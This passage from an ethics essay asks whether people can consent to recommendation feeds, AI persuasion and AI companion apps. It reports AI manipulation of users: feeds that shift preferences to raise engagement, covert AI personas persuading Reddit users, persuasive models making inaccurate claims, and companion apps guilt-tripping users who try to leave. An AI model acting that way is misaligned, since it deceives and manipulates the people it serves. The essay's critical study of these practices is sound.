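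A default usually works even when people know about it, so employers can seldom justify keeping quiet about one by saying that disclosure would defeat it. Ben has even less excuse for hiding his fee. His workers have reason to want to know that he profits from the plan he chose for them, and he could tell them in one line on the form. They could rationally agree to the plan and even to the fee, but it is hard to see how they could rationally agree to his hiding the fee from them.

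## Does using a recommendation feed amount to consenting to its steering?

A pension default is a single influence that an employer can describe in a sentence. A recommendation feed selects something new to show every few seconds, and what a viewer sees today may change what she wants to see next month. We need to know how the feed makes these selections before we can ask whether she consents to this influence.

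### How a feed ranks what it shows

Suppose Ines opens a video app. Its software first picks a few hundred candidates from millions of videos, perhaps from accounts she follows or from what people with similar habits have watched. It then uses records of her behaviour to predict how she would react to each one, such as how likely she is to like or reply to it and how long she would watch. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight the company has chosen, adds the results to give each candidate a score, and shows her the highest-scoring videos first.

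In this example, the company gives 1 point for a like, 10 for a reply and 0.1 for each second of viewing. These values and the predictions below are invented.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Expected seconds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two celebrities arguing | 2% | 8% | 25 | 3.32 |
| Cooking lesson | 10% | 1% | 20 | 2.20 |
| Friend's holiday clip | 30% | 2% | 4 | 0.90 |

The argument comes first, although it is the video Ines is least likely to like. Now suppose the company also asks users whether they were glad to have seen each video, and predicts a 20 per cent chance that Ines would say yes to the argument, 70 per cent for the cooking lesson and 90 per cent for the holiday clip. If a yes is worth 5 points, the scores become 4.32, 5.70 and 5.40, and the argument drops to last place because the company changed what it counts, even though the software's other predictions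 about her stayed the same.

Engagement optimisation means choosing weights that favour clicks, replies and viewing time. Isola (2026) explains in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* that it usually works together with other app features. Infinite scroll and autoplay keep videos coming without a pause, and notifications bring people back. Users also can't tell whether the next post will be any good. Isola compares this uncertainty to a slot machine's and says it makes people more likely to continue.

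### When the feed changes what she wants

So far the feed has only responded to tastes Ines already has. But a system trained to maximise engagement also has an incentive to change its users' preferences, as Ashton and Franklin (2022) point out in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*.

Suppose cooking lessons would keep Ines watching for 20 minutes a day. Celebrity arguments would hold her for 15 minutes a day at first, but after ten days she would know who had fallen out with whom and would watch for 40. A system trained to maximise today's viewing shows her cooking. A system trained to maximise viewing over 30 days shows her arguments, because they add up to 950 minutes and the cooking lessons to 600. The second system gets less viewing for the first ten days, while she acquires a taste for the arguments.

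A system can also change Ines's tastes without planning ahead. If she watches one argument out of curiosity, the software predicts that she will watch another and shows it to her, and she may come to like them. Ashton and Franklin add that a recommender's predictions can improve because people have become more predictable. The company may then be unable to tell from its records whether the software has learned what Ines likes, whether she has changed on her own, or whether the recommendations have changed her behavior in ways that raise the software's score.

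The evidence that Ashton and Franklin cite for these effects comes from simulations, which can show that an algorithm would exploit changeable tastes if people had them, but not how much real feeds change people. *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems* (Varshney, 2020) mentions an experiment on a related technology with actual users, whose writing became shorter, more predictable and less colourful when phones and email programs suggested words. This makes it more plausible that software can make people predictable, but choosing a suggested word is very different from acquiring a new interest.

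### Knowing about the ranking and refusing it

On the possible consent reading, Ines must be able to know what the company is doing and to refuse it. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, addresses both. Article 27 requires all but the smallest platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour.

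General announcements seemed too weak for canteen nudges, but they work better for feeds. If Ines reads that the app ranks videos by her predicted watch time, she knows why each video is there, so she doesn't have to spot the influence each time.

But she may not learn from a list of criteria that the ranking could change her tastes. She could know that the app counts viewing time and still have no idea that she might care about celebrity feuds by Christmas. She would then have a chance to agree to the ranking, but hardly to the change in her tastes. The company may not know about the change either, in which case it isn't relying on her ignorance. If its engineers had found the effect and kept quiet because users would object, the company would fail Korsgaard's test, as Ben does when he hides his fee.

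Turning off profiling also lets Ines refuse only personalisation. The platform could still choose videos to keep people watching, for example by showing everyone in Portugal the ones that most Portuguese viewers watch longest, without predicting anything about her in particular. And if the app went back to the personalised feed whenever she reopened it, she would have to turn profiling off again each time.

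Some controls may not work. In November 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* that the more a TikTok user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. According to Qazinform's *TikTok accused of trapping users in harmful content loops* (2026), investigators also found that the "Not interested" button may fail to change the recommendations, because the algorithm gives viewing time more weight than users' explicit requests.

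The invented scores show how this could happen. Suppose Ines presses "Not interested" on the celebrity argument, and the software takes 1 point off every similar video. The next argument scores 2.32, still higher than the cooking lesson's 2.20. She therefore gets another argument, even though she used the button the app provides for refusing them.

TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", as Euronews reported in *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). They are preliminary, and the company can still challenge them. If the findings are right, TikTok's users have less power over their feeds than the button suggests. They can delete the app, but if that is the only way to avoid the steering, they have not had much chance to refuse it.

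Whether this counts as mere use under Korsgaard's test depends on why the button is weak. The button may just be badly designed. But if the company keeps it weak because a stronger one would reduce viewing time, its plan depends on users being unable to refuse, like Ben's demand for a signed letter.

Limits on screen time raise a different problem. In July 2026, the Commission reached a preliminary finding against Meta over Instagram and Facebook. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of risking mental health with addictive designs* reports the Commission's view that the time management tools Meta turns on for teenagers "can be easily dismissed". If Ines sets a limit at noon and can cancel it with one tap at midnight, she has almost no power at noon over what happens at midnight, although being able to dismiss a reminder is also a kind of control. Nora had power over her later choices because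 her flatmate had hidden her cigarettes.

The Commission suggested that Meta turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default. This is a nudge, because users could turn them back on but many probably wouldn't bother. It is easier to justify than most nudges on the possible consent reading, because the videos would stop at intervals and let people decide whether they want another.

### Does accepting the terms count as agreeing?

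A company could say that Ines agreed by tapping "I accept" when she opened her account. On Kleingeld's version of the actual consent reading, the tap counts as consent only if she understood how the company would use her and for what end.

Most people don't read the terms they accept. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 university students to sign up for a made-up social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy by choosing a quick-join option. Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on it, though it would have taken about half an hour to read. Under the terms of service, users would give up their first-born child as payment, and the network might share their data with their employers and the US National Security Agency. Ninety-eight per cent of participants missed these clauses.

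The students may have guessed that no real company could enforce such terms, or trusted a site their university seemed to approve. But if almost nobody noticed a clause about first-born children, few people are likely to notice a paragraph about ranking criteria. A platform that discloses its ranking criteria in its terms gives people a chance to learn about them but has little reason to believe they have, so it can't rely on their acceptance.

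People do know some things without reading the terms. Most adults who use a video app presumably realise that it shows adverts and that the company wants them to keep watching. Newspaper readers know much the same, and we don't usually say that editors merely use a reader by putting an exciting story on the front page. So Ines may tacitly agree to let an app compete for her attention by showing her good videos.

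But this agreement has limits. "Somehow, for profit" is too vague a description of what the app does to Ines, just as it was for the shop and its customers. She hasn't agreed to let the company ignore her when she says she isn't interested. Nor has she agreed to a method introduced three years after she joined, unless the company told her about it and she had a real chance to turn it down. The app can also test thousands of variations on Ines until it finds what keeps her up, whereas the newspaper prints the same front page for everyone.

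Varshney says that people usually don't give informed consent when they use recommender systems, and that online services often offer their terms on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. The second complaint is weaker, because a cinema also offers its terms on that basis and its customers consent to them when they buy a ticket. Such terms become a problem when leaving is hard for reasons unrelated to the quality of the service, for example because a school announces its football matches only on Facebook. A parent who joins for the matches has accepted an account, but it is hard to argue that she has also accepted a feed designed to hold her attention, when the company could easily have given her the announcements without it.

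Kleingeld's account also requires the company to make its use of Ines depend on her consent as a matter of moral principle. A company could come close to this by asking new users, on a screen with nothing else on it, whether they want a feed designed to keep them watching, and by giving those who say no a feed that isn't. The company would lose viewing time, and the amount lost would be a fair measure of how many people had been watching without agreeing.

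### What people reveal by staying

Platforms can reply that users show what they want by coming back. Nobody makes Ines open the app, so if she spends two hours a day on it, she apparently prefers it to the other things she could be doing. Her behavior may also be better evidence of what she wants than her answers to a survey. Economists call a preference shown by behavior a *revealed preference*, and one that a person reports when asked a *stated preference*.

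This reply bears mainly on the rational consent reading, because if Ines keeps using something, that is some evidence that she has reason to. The reply has considerable merit. Ashton and Franklin note that people may misreport their preferences and that the wording of a question can influence their answers. Someone who tells a researcher that she wants more documentaries may be embarrassed about what she enjoys.

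But revealed preferences have problems too. As Ashton and Franklin also note, people can only choose among the options they have. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, the economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth studied how much this matters for social media. In their experiments, they offered more than 1,000 US college students money to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They asked students how much they would need if everyone else stayed on the platform, and how they would value having the other students at their university deactivate too.

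According to their 2023 working paper, TikTok users wanted an average of $59 to leave while the others stayed, and Instagram users wanted $47. But if the others left too, users were willing to pay an average of $28 to be without TikTok and $10 to be without Instagram. So it is possible to use a platform actively and still wish it didn't exist, as many of these users did, because they didn't want to be the only ones missing out.

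So a student who stays on TikTok shows that she prefers being on it to being left out, but not that she is glad of it. She may have sufficient reason to open an account, given what everybody else is doing, but the company can't infer that she has reason to accept every way it might treat her there. These findings come from students, whose friends are probably unusually likely to be on the same platforms, and they concern platforms as a whole, not what people think of the ranking.

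Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied Twitter's ranking of posts in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected posts from two versions of each person's timeline, one selected by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm and the other made up of the latest posts from accounts the person followed. The participants then answered questions about each post, including how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

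Of the political posts the algorithm selected, 62 per cent expressed anger and 46 per cent expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52 per cent and 38 per cent in the chronological timeline. Users said the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about their opponents, and they didn't prefer these posts to the chronological ones. Across all topics, however, they slightly preferred what the algorithm chose.

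This last result gives the platforms some support. Overall, Twitter's ranking gave people slightly more of what they said they wanted, so it did not always work against them. It did badly in one area, where anger keeps people engaged without making them glad of what they read. Milli and colleagues also tried ranking posts by users' stated preferences, which reduced angry and hostile content but may have made people less likely to see posts from the other side. The audit covers one platform in one month, so other feeds could do better or worse.

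In *Kantian Ethics and the Attention Economy*, Aylsworth and Castro (2024) give further evidence that people can use a product without endorsing how they use it. Nearly 60 per cent of adults in a 2022 Gallup poll said that they used their phones too much. They also describe a study in which economists paid people to quit Facebook for four weeks. Users asked for about $180 on average, yet most of those who quit reported being happier, and they used Facebook much less after the study. Many would presumably have asked for less if they had known how they would feel. On Parfit's principle, the amount they asked for should count for little because they lacked this information.

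It may still be rational for some people to agree to an engagement-ranked feed. A man with a dull forty-minute bus ride may have good reason to want whatever holds his attention, as long as he puts his phone away when he gets off. Ines's case is different if she means to be asleep by eleven and the feed keeps her up until one. We can compare her feed with having no app, but also with a version the company could offer that shows her the same friends and cooking lessons and stops at the time she chose. She has good reason to prefer that version and no reason of her own to prefer the current one, so it is hard to see how she could rationally agree to the company withholding it. The company could ask her when she wants to stop, much as Anna could ask new workers whether they have expensive debts.

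### The capacity to set ends

Aylsworth and Castro object to engagement optimisation on grounds that don't depend on consent. They argue that technology companies treat their users as mere means by maximising engagement for profit with little or no regard for users' capacity to set and pursue ends.

They give two separate arguments for this. The first is that the products weaken the capacity. They quote a woman they call Esther, who says she buys books and opens them, but then "I black out and I'm on Instagram". Esther has set herself an end and can't carry it out. In discussing employers, they compare workplace messaging to a compulsory pill that makes people work harder for eight hours but leaves them struggling to read a novel or sleep afterwards. A feed could have the same kind of side effect. Ines would lose the hour she chose to give it, and if it left her unable to concentrate the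 next day, it would also damage her ability to do everything else she cares about.

The strength of this argument depends on the evidence. Aylsworth and Castro cite an analysis of 41 studies in which problematic smartphone use among young people was associated with depression, anxiety, poor sleep and worse results at school. But anxious teenagers who sleep badly may also reach for their phones more, so we can't infer from the association how much the phones caused. Aylsworth and Castro also acknowledge that deliberate use of technology can *enhance* people's autonomy.

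The second argument avoids this uncertainty. They argue that a company wrongs its users by designing products with total disregard for their capacity to set their own goals, even if the products never harm anyone. They compare this with an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because he is Black. The plane crashes and kills everyone on board, so the refusal saved his life, but the airline still wronged him.

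This argument is persuasive about disregard. Like Kleingeld's account, it focuses on the agent's principles, and it would apply even to users who had read and accepted everything. But Aylsworth and Castro also say that placing temptations in people's path is wrong whether or not they give in. Taken literally, that would condemn a cake shop opposite a gym. The baker differs from the company in the earlier example because she doesn't make it harder for her customers to act on a decision to stop. She closes at six, and if a regular asked her not to offer him cake any more, she would presumably agree.

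Companies have long known about alternatives. In 2013, Tristan Harris, then at Google, gave his colleagues a presentation suggesting that they interrupt people less, hold back unimportant notifications, deliver messages in batches, and keep temptations out of the way while people are trying to finish something. According to Aylsworth and Castro, he resigned when he realised he couldn't change much. A company that has heard these suggestions and rejects them because they would reduce viewing time can't say it never thought about its users' ends.

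Aylsworth and Castro suggest that companies could charge monthly fees instead of relying on advertising. This might help, but their own example of *CoComelon* shows why it may not be enough. The children's programme broke viewing records on Netflix, which charges a monthly fee. They report that its producer runs a lab that tracks young children's eye movements and notes when a child looks away. The children can't consent to this, and their parents' subscriptions didn't remove the motive for doing it.

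### Asking before changing someone's tastes

A feed's effect on her later preferences is the hardest part for Ines to consent to, because she can't foresee it. Ashton and Franklin propose that recommender systems should learn people's *meta-preferences*, meaning what they want their preferences to be. For example, someone with a guilty pleasure likes a certain kind of film but wishes she didn't. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms and wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out.

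Ashton and Franklin argue that we can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones without this information. Other researchers have proposed removing a system's incentive to change people, or penalising it for changes that random content wouldn't have caused. Ashton and Franklin object that such methods ignore what the person wants. For example, a feed that gradually got the author to enjoy mushrooms would change him in a way that random videos wouldn't, but he would be grateful.

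People also have preferences about *how* they change. Ines might be happy to become interested in politics by reading about it, but not because an app fed her outrage. Ashton and Franklin therefore suggest that if a system could predict how a recommendation would change someone, it could ask for that person's consent first. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content before they watch it. The system could also show Ines what it has inferred about her tastes. If it had inferred that she loves musicals from the 1970s, she could respond that she had only been looking after her aunt that week.

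This is a promising way to make consent possible because it gives people notice in time to refuse. But it is much harder than classifying films. A single video probably changes Ines very little, and no one can say which of the 200 she watched this week made her care about celebrity feuds. Asking her about every video would also be too tiresome. It would make more sense to ask about the general direction of change, such as "We could show you more politics over the next few months, and people who watch a lot of it often become angrier about it. Do you want that?" She could then agree to a kind of change and withdraw later, as a worker can from a default pension plan.

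Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could aim to change someone's meta-preferences and then treat the changed ones as permission. That permission would count for no more than the approval of Beth, the brainwashed lecturer. One precaution would be to ask people what they want before the feed can influence them, ask again later, and compare their answers with those of people using a feed without personalised ranking. If the first group came to approve of more and more viewing and the second didn't, the first group's approval would be poor evidence of consent.

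Meta-preferences can also be bad for the person who has them. A teenager with an eating disorder may like videos about extreme dieting and be proud of liking them. Under Ashton and Franklin's scheme, a feed that showed her more of them would respect both her preference and her meta-preference, even though she has decisive reasons to refuse the videos. The proposal therefore helps most with the possible and actual consent readings. Under the rational consent reading, the company would also have to consider how the videos are likely to affect her.

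A company that earns money from viewing time has a reason to word its questions to users so that they say yes, and it could test hundreds of wordings to find the one that gets the most people to agree. Users' answers would deserve more trust if somebody else wrote the questions.

### What a jury and the European Commission decided

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harm to a young woman called Kaley, who had used their platforms since childhood. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that the jury found both companies had designed and operated the platforms negligently and had failed to warn users adequately of risks to minors that the companies knew about. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it as punishment, and assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta. The jurors weren't unanimous, and both companies said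 they would appeal. Meta argued that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app".

The case concerned design because US law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. According to The Indian Express's *Social media addiction trial* (2026), jurors had to consider how the companies structured their feeds and drew people back, and decide whether the companies owed Kaley a duty of care, breached it and thereby harmed her. The companies' conduct didn't have to be the only cause of the harm. In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict, MediaPost reported in *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

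None of these questions was about whether Kaley consented to the ranking. The finding about warnings comes closest, because people can't consent to risks that a company hides from them. But she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, when she was too young to genuinely consent even to a risk that someone had explained to her. An adult like Ines could use the verdict as evidence that a court may treat the design of a feed as careless. It gives her much less support for arguing that tapping "I accept" wasn't consent. The jury also found that the companies had acted with "malice, oppression or fraud", but any one of the three was enough for that finding, so we can't infer that the companies had deceived Kaley.

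The European Commission's findings don't settle whether users consent either. Its first preliminary finding on addictive design, against TikTok in February 2026, was that the company had failed to assess adequately how features such as infinite scroll could harm users' wellbeing (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The findings against Meta in July and TikTok in November also concern assessing and reducing risks. A platform could in principle breach these duties even if all its users had agreed to everything, or meet them with a feed that did little harm but that nobody had agreed to.

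*Press-Release Governance* (2026), a post on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, calls the legal basis of the Meta finding "contestable" and argues that the decision makes more sense as strategy and symbolism. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine each company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. Some of the changes the Commission wants would make consent easier. If TikTok gave more weight to what users ask for and stopped ranking by viewing time, as the Commission proposes, pressing "Not interested" would be much more likely to work.

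## Can people consent to being persuaded by an AI system?

A feed selects what Ines sees but rarely argues for anything, whereas a chatbot can argue with her, and she can answer back. People don't normally need permission to argue with one another, and a colleague wouldn't usually ask for consent before disagreeing about a film. So if persuasion by an AI system needs consent, the reason must be something that ordinary arguments lack, such as a hidden speaker or purpose.

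### The hidden debaters on Reddit

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a symbol called a delta. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments in these debates without telling anyone. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a short write-up, describes the experiment.

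The researchers assigned each post at random to one of three kinds of reply. For generic replies, language models were given only the post. For personalised replies, another model first used the author's last 100 posts and comments to guess their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. The third kind came from a model trained on past comments that had earned deltas. The software drafted 16 replies to each post, another model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner after waiting at least ten minutes.

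Personalised replies received a delta 18 per cent of the time, generic replies 17 per cent, and replies in the forum's own style 9 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for ordinary users' replies.

These results are weaker than they look. The researchers didn't randomly assign posts to human or AI replies, so the posts they picked may have differed from the rest. They commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only the 478 that weren't later deleted. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8 per cent, though the comment count may include follow-ups. The gap between personalised and generic replies is too small to show that profiling people helped.

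The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but said the topic was important enough to justify it. They said they had checked every comment for harm, and that disclosing the AI "would have rendered the study unfeasible". The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but at first defended publication, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal. It later said the results would not be published, and Reddit's top lawyer said the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal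 Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

The best defence of the experiment is that these people had asked for arguments against their views, but they had asked under certain rules. Similarly, a chess player who enters a club tournament agrees that his opponents may try to beat him, but not that they may secretly consult a computer.

On the possible consent reading, the users had no chance to refuse an AI opponent or a part in the study. The researchers' explanation that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible counts against them, because they must have expected people to respond differently or the moderators to stop them. Either way, their plan depended on the users' ignorance. They could have asked for consent to the practice instead of to each comment. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them beforehand.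 The moderators might have posted a notice that some comments in the coming months would come from AI, and let anyone opt out. Users would then have known about the practice without knowing which comments were AI-written, much as family members know that they mislead one another about birthdays.

The actual consent reading leads to the same verdict more directly, because the researchers used people for a study regardless of whether those people agreed.

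The rational consent reading is less clear, and the university's first response resembles it. One user in the write-up thought that teachers of subjects in high demand should earn more. If an AI account had given him a good argument against this, he would have got what he came for. But a false persona gives the user false evidence. If a user changes his view of abuse victims because of what a trauma counsellor says she sees at work, and the counsellor doesn't exist, he can hardly have had sufficient reason to agree to being persuaded that way. Researchers can also study AI persuasion with volunteers, though in less natural conditions, so it is harder to argue that the benefits required secrecy.

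### Arguing with volunteers

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report three experiments they ran in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025. The experiments had 76,977 participants in total, though some people took part more than once. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. A consent form had told them that they might talk to an AI.

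The researchers told the models to use one of eight strategies. Giving facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points relative to a control group, compared with 8.3 points for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Appealing to people's moral values and drawing out their views before arguing both did worse than the plain instruction. Each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Personalisation added less than half a point. Among people who had talked to GPT-4o, one of the models, about two-fifths of the effect remained a month later.

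But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Overall, 81 per cent of claims were rated accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinion by about 16 points, and 30 per cent of their claims were inaccurate.

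*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues they expected to argue best, and the researchers paid them to prepare. The table gives the average change in opinion compared with a control group, and how much further the AI systems moved opinion than the humans did.

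| Human persuaders | Change they produced (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They still trailed the AI by about 4 points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters did. Its replies had averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. The limits also cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

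In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 15p more on average than those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They also couldn't detect any lasting effect on donations. Participants had volunteered for a paid survey, and people who haven't may not want to discuss housing policy with a chatbot for 14 minutes.

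### Too many claims to check

Suppose Omar knows that he is talking to an AI system and that a campaign group has told it to change his mind about a new railway. He can ask it for sources, argue back or close the window, so on the possible consent reading he seems well placed to refuse.

Omar can't check the AI system's claims as he goes along, because it makes 37 of them in 14 minutes, or about one every 23 seconds. But he can still refuse to accept a claim he hasn't checked, by saying "I'll look into that" and keeping his opinion for now.

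Whether Omar is reasoning well depends on why the number of claims affects him. Hackenburg and colleagues mention three possibilities: each claim might add a little weight, more claims might give a person a better chance of meeting one that matters to her, or she might take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. In the first two cases, Omar may be responding to reasons. In the third, he is using a simple rule that is sensible with people, since a neighbour who can recite 37 facts about a railway has probably studied it. But a language model can produce as many claims for almost any position. So Omar has an exclusionary reason, in Parmer's sense, to ignore the number of claims, but only if he knows that he is talking to a language model and what such models can do.

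The false claims are a more serious problem because people seem to be bad at noticing them. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

The campaign group could reply that it doesn't rely on falsehoods, and the earlier experiments give this reply some support. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use made-up information, it became less accurate but not significantly more persuasive. They found some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause.

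But the group may still be relying on Omar's ignorance of the error rate. Suppose it knows that more than a third of the system's claims are inaccurate. If it wouldn't print that above the chat window because people would stop listening, it fails Korsgaard's test in the same way as an employer who hides his fee. If it has never checked the system's accuracy, its conduct fits the account of manipulation as careless influence in *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021).

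On the actual consent reading, Omar agreed to the conversation before he heard any false claims, so he can't have agreed because of them. But if he then donates to the campaign because of a false claim about journey times, he hasn't consented to the donation in Kleingeld's sense, because she doesn't count consent that results from misinformation as genuine.

Whether Omar would rationally consent depends largely on what he would otherwise have heard. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. If the alternative is a misleading leaflet, he may have good reason to accept an accurate chatbot's attempt to persuade him. He has no such reason to accept an inaccurate chatbot if the group could have used a better model or checked its claims first.

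### When the app won't say goodbye

Users of companion apps generally know that the friend or partner they are talking to is artificial. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a 2025 study by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, examined how six popular apps responded to 1,200 farewells. About two in five responses used an emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving. Some appealed to guilt, some hinted at something users would miss, and some described the character holding them back.

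De Freitas and colleagues then tested such responses on 3,300 American adults. The most effective ones increased activity after the goodbye up to 14-fold, though people who have just said goodbye normally write very little, so this may not mean many extra messages. Participants stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made them more inclined to stop using the app altogether.

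Suppose Lena tells her AI companion that she is going to bed, and it replies that it will be lonely without her. This influence doesn't have to be hidden, and Klenk gives guilt trips as an example of manipulation that isn't. If Lena believes that the character will suffer, and the company has no reason to think it will, she is also being deceived. But she may know how the app works and feel guilty anyway, as people cry at films about invented characters.

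On the possible consent reading, Lena can refuse by closing the app. Under Korsgaard's standard, refusal is still possible even if it is unpleasant. But we can also ask about the company's plan, as we did when Ben made workers post a letter to leave his pension fund. The message appears just when Lena has decided to leave. If the company chose that moment because it expects people like her to find leaving hard, its plan depends on weakening her power to refuse.

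The company might say that nobody wrote the message, because the model learned it from human conversations. In *Online manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk (2022) discuss the common view that manipulation requires an agent with intentions, which would seem to mean that the software can't manipulate anyone. They quote Marcia Baron's example of a strange apology, in which someone says he is sorry for manipulating you but didn't realise he was doing it. Even if this view is right, the company loses its excuse once it has seen how its app answers goodbyes and kept those answers because they lengthen conversations.

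The actual consent reading works better here than it did with feeds, because Lena has explicitly said she is leaving, while Ines never told her app whether she agreed to another video. Lena agreed to a conversation and has now ended it. One polite question might be harmless, since people often say "one more thing" at the door. But if the app ignores her goodbye or keeps pressing her, the company no longer makes its use of her depend on her consent.

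Lena could have agreed to this in advance, for example by asking for a possessive character in a romantic drama she is writing with the app. She should then be able to step outside the story and have the app take "I really have to go" literally.

On the rational consent reading, Lena may have good reason to use a companion app, for example because she is lonely. But we should compare the app with a version that says goodnight when she does. If people stay longer out of anger or curiosity, the extra minutes are poor evidence that they had reason to stay.

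### Is it enough to know that it is an AI?

Lena's case suggests that it isn't. Experiments on labels also suggest that knowing an AI wrote a message changes its persuasive effect less than people might expect. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, others read that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label.

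The messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average. Nearly 95 per cent of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far people changed their minds or how accurate they thought the message was. Inattention may explain why some disclosed nudges still work, but it is unlikely to explain this result. However, the study tested a single message, not a conversation, and the label described the AI as an expert. A label saying "written by a chatbot that often makes mistakes" might have had more effect.

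In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested conversations about candidates in national elections. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and it still changed their preferences.

As with defaults, if an influence still works after it is disclosed, it doesn't depend on concealment. The label is still worth having, because some people would refuse to argue with software at all, and they can't refuse if they don't know they're talking to it. But "This is an AI" identifies only the speaker, and a person may need to know two other things.

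Suppose Priya is looking for a mattress and chats with an assistant on a shop's website. A label at the top identifies it as an AI. She doesn't know that the shop has given it the *aim* of recommending the mattress with the highest profit margin. She also doesn't know that it is *tailoring* its pitch to her, stressing how well people sleep after a fresh start because it has inferred from her messages that she recently separated.

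People can know who is trying to persuade them, what the aim is, or that the message is tailored to them, without knowing the other two. The users of r/ChangeMyView knew the aim, since anyone who answers a post there is supposed to challenge the author's view, but they were wrong about who was speaking and didn't know about the tailoring.

For Kleingeld, Priya must know which end she will serve and how the shop plans to use her, so she needs to know about both the aim and the tailoring. The aim matters most for O'Neill and Korsgaard, because Priya can't decide whether to help the shop sell its most profitable mattress if she thinks the assistant is looking for the best one for her.

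In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, tailoring hardly made the models more persuasive, so it would matter less if we cared only about its effect on opinions. But Priya might strongly object to software guessing that her marriage has ended, even if she didn't mind losing an argument to it. The guess may also be more useful in selling her a mattress, or over months of conversation with an AI companion, than in a short political discussion.

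The assistant's exact method of persuasion is harder to disclose. Carroll and colleagues write that people can't consent to covert influence, but also that even designers don't fully understand what their systems do. If consent required a full explanation, nobody could consent. It is more reasonable to require the shop to disclose the aim it gave the assistant and the personal information the assistant uses.

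People should also be told before the conversation that it is meant to change their minds. A worker may be able to undo a default, but someone who learns of this aim afterwards can't simply drop the belief she has formed. She may no longer remember which of her reasons came from the chatbot.

### Good reasons with one left out

A system could be open about being an AI, say nothing false, and still mislead a person by what it leaves out. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, discusses a human case in which a woman is arguing with a friend about abortion. She chooses not to mention some facts about foetal development that would make him doubt her position, because she thinks he would be wrong to doubt it.

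Breakey uses the term "rational manipulation" for cases where a persuader sincerely believes her conclusion and thinks that reason supports it, but deliberately withholds a true piece of evidence that the other person might count against it. She does this so that he won't reach what she thinks is the wrong conclusion. He must also have no compelling reason to expect her to withhold evidence. Putting her best arguments first doesn't count, and neither does leaving something out because time is short.

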